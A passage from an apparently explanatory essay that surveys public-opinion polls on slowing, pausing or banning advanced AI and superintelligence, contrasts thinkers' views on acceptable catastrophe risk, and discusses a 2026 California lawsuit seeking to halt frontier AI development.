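Fewer seem to want AI stopped altogether. The CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation.

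People may want to ban superintelligence while keeping other kinds of AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence completely. This figure doesn't show how many voters want the pause and how many want the ban.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, asked 2,000 US adults directly about superhuman AI between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It found that 64% wanted nobody to develop it until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development. By "proven" they probably meant the sort of evidence that regulators require for a drug, not a mathematical proof, since three-quarters wanted strong regulation and preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation.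 Most also expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway, according to the institute's full report.

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, while experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. Nine in ten respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust (Noetel, 2026).

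Some surveys asked people to weigh benefits against risks:

- In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted speed, even at the price of mistakes (Axios' *Americans to business* (2025)).
- Gallup found that 80% of US adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.
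- In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits.

None of these questions gives a probability of extinction or a number of extra years of life. People who accept delayed "breakthroughs" might answer differently if the delay meant their mother would die of cancer, and people who don't object to creating AI might do so if it had a 10% chance of killing them.

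Age also seems to matter less than Bostrom's reasoning implies. Axios reports that the preference for going slowly was consistent across generations, although older people have much more to gain from going fast. Perhaps they doubt the promised cures or care about their grandchildren. A separate Gallup survey with Bentley University found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. That fits with the young having more reason to wait, but the questions covered AI's overall effects, business and jobs, not superintelligence.

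Decker and Häggström therefore have little direct evidence for their opposite guesses about what people would accept. Decker thinks everyone would take some risk for immortality. Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Judging by the polls, Americans look very unlikely to consent to a fast, unregulated launch. But they are only about 4% of the world's population, so the polls can't show whether most people worldwide would agree with them.

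### Asking a court to decide

In November 2026, opponents of frontier AI sued in California to halt development of the most advanced models. They are in effect asking a court to decide for everyone whether that development should continue.

A court can protect people whom a majority would outvote, and a lawsuit might force companies to disclose what they know about the danger. But a judge who halted development would be deciding for billions of people who had no say, including patients hoping for a cure. The order would bind only the companies in the case, so a rival elsewhere could still expose everyone to the risk.
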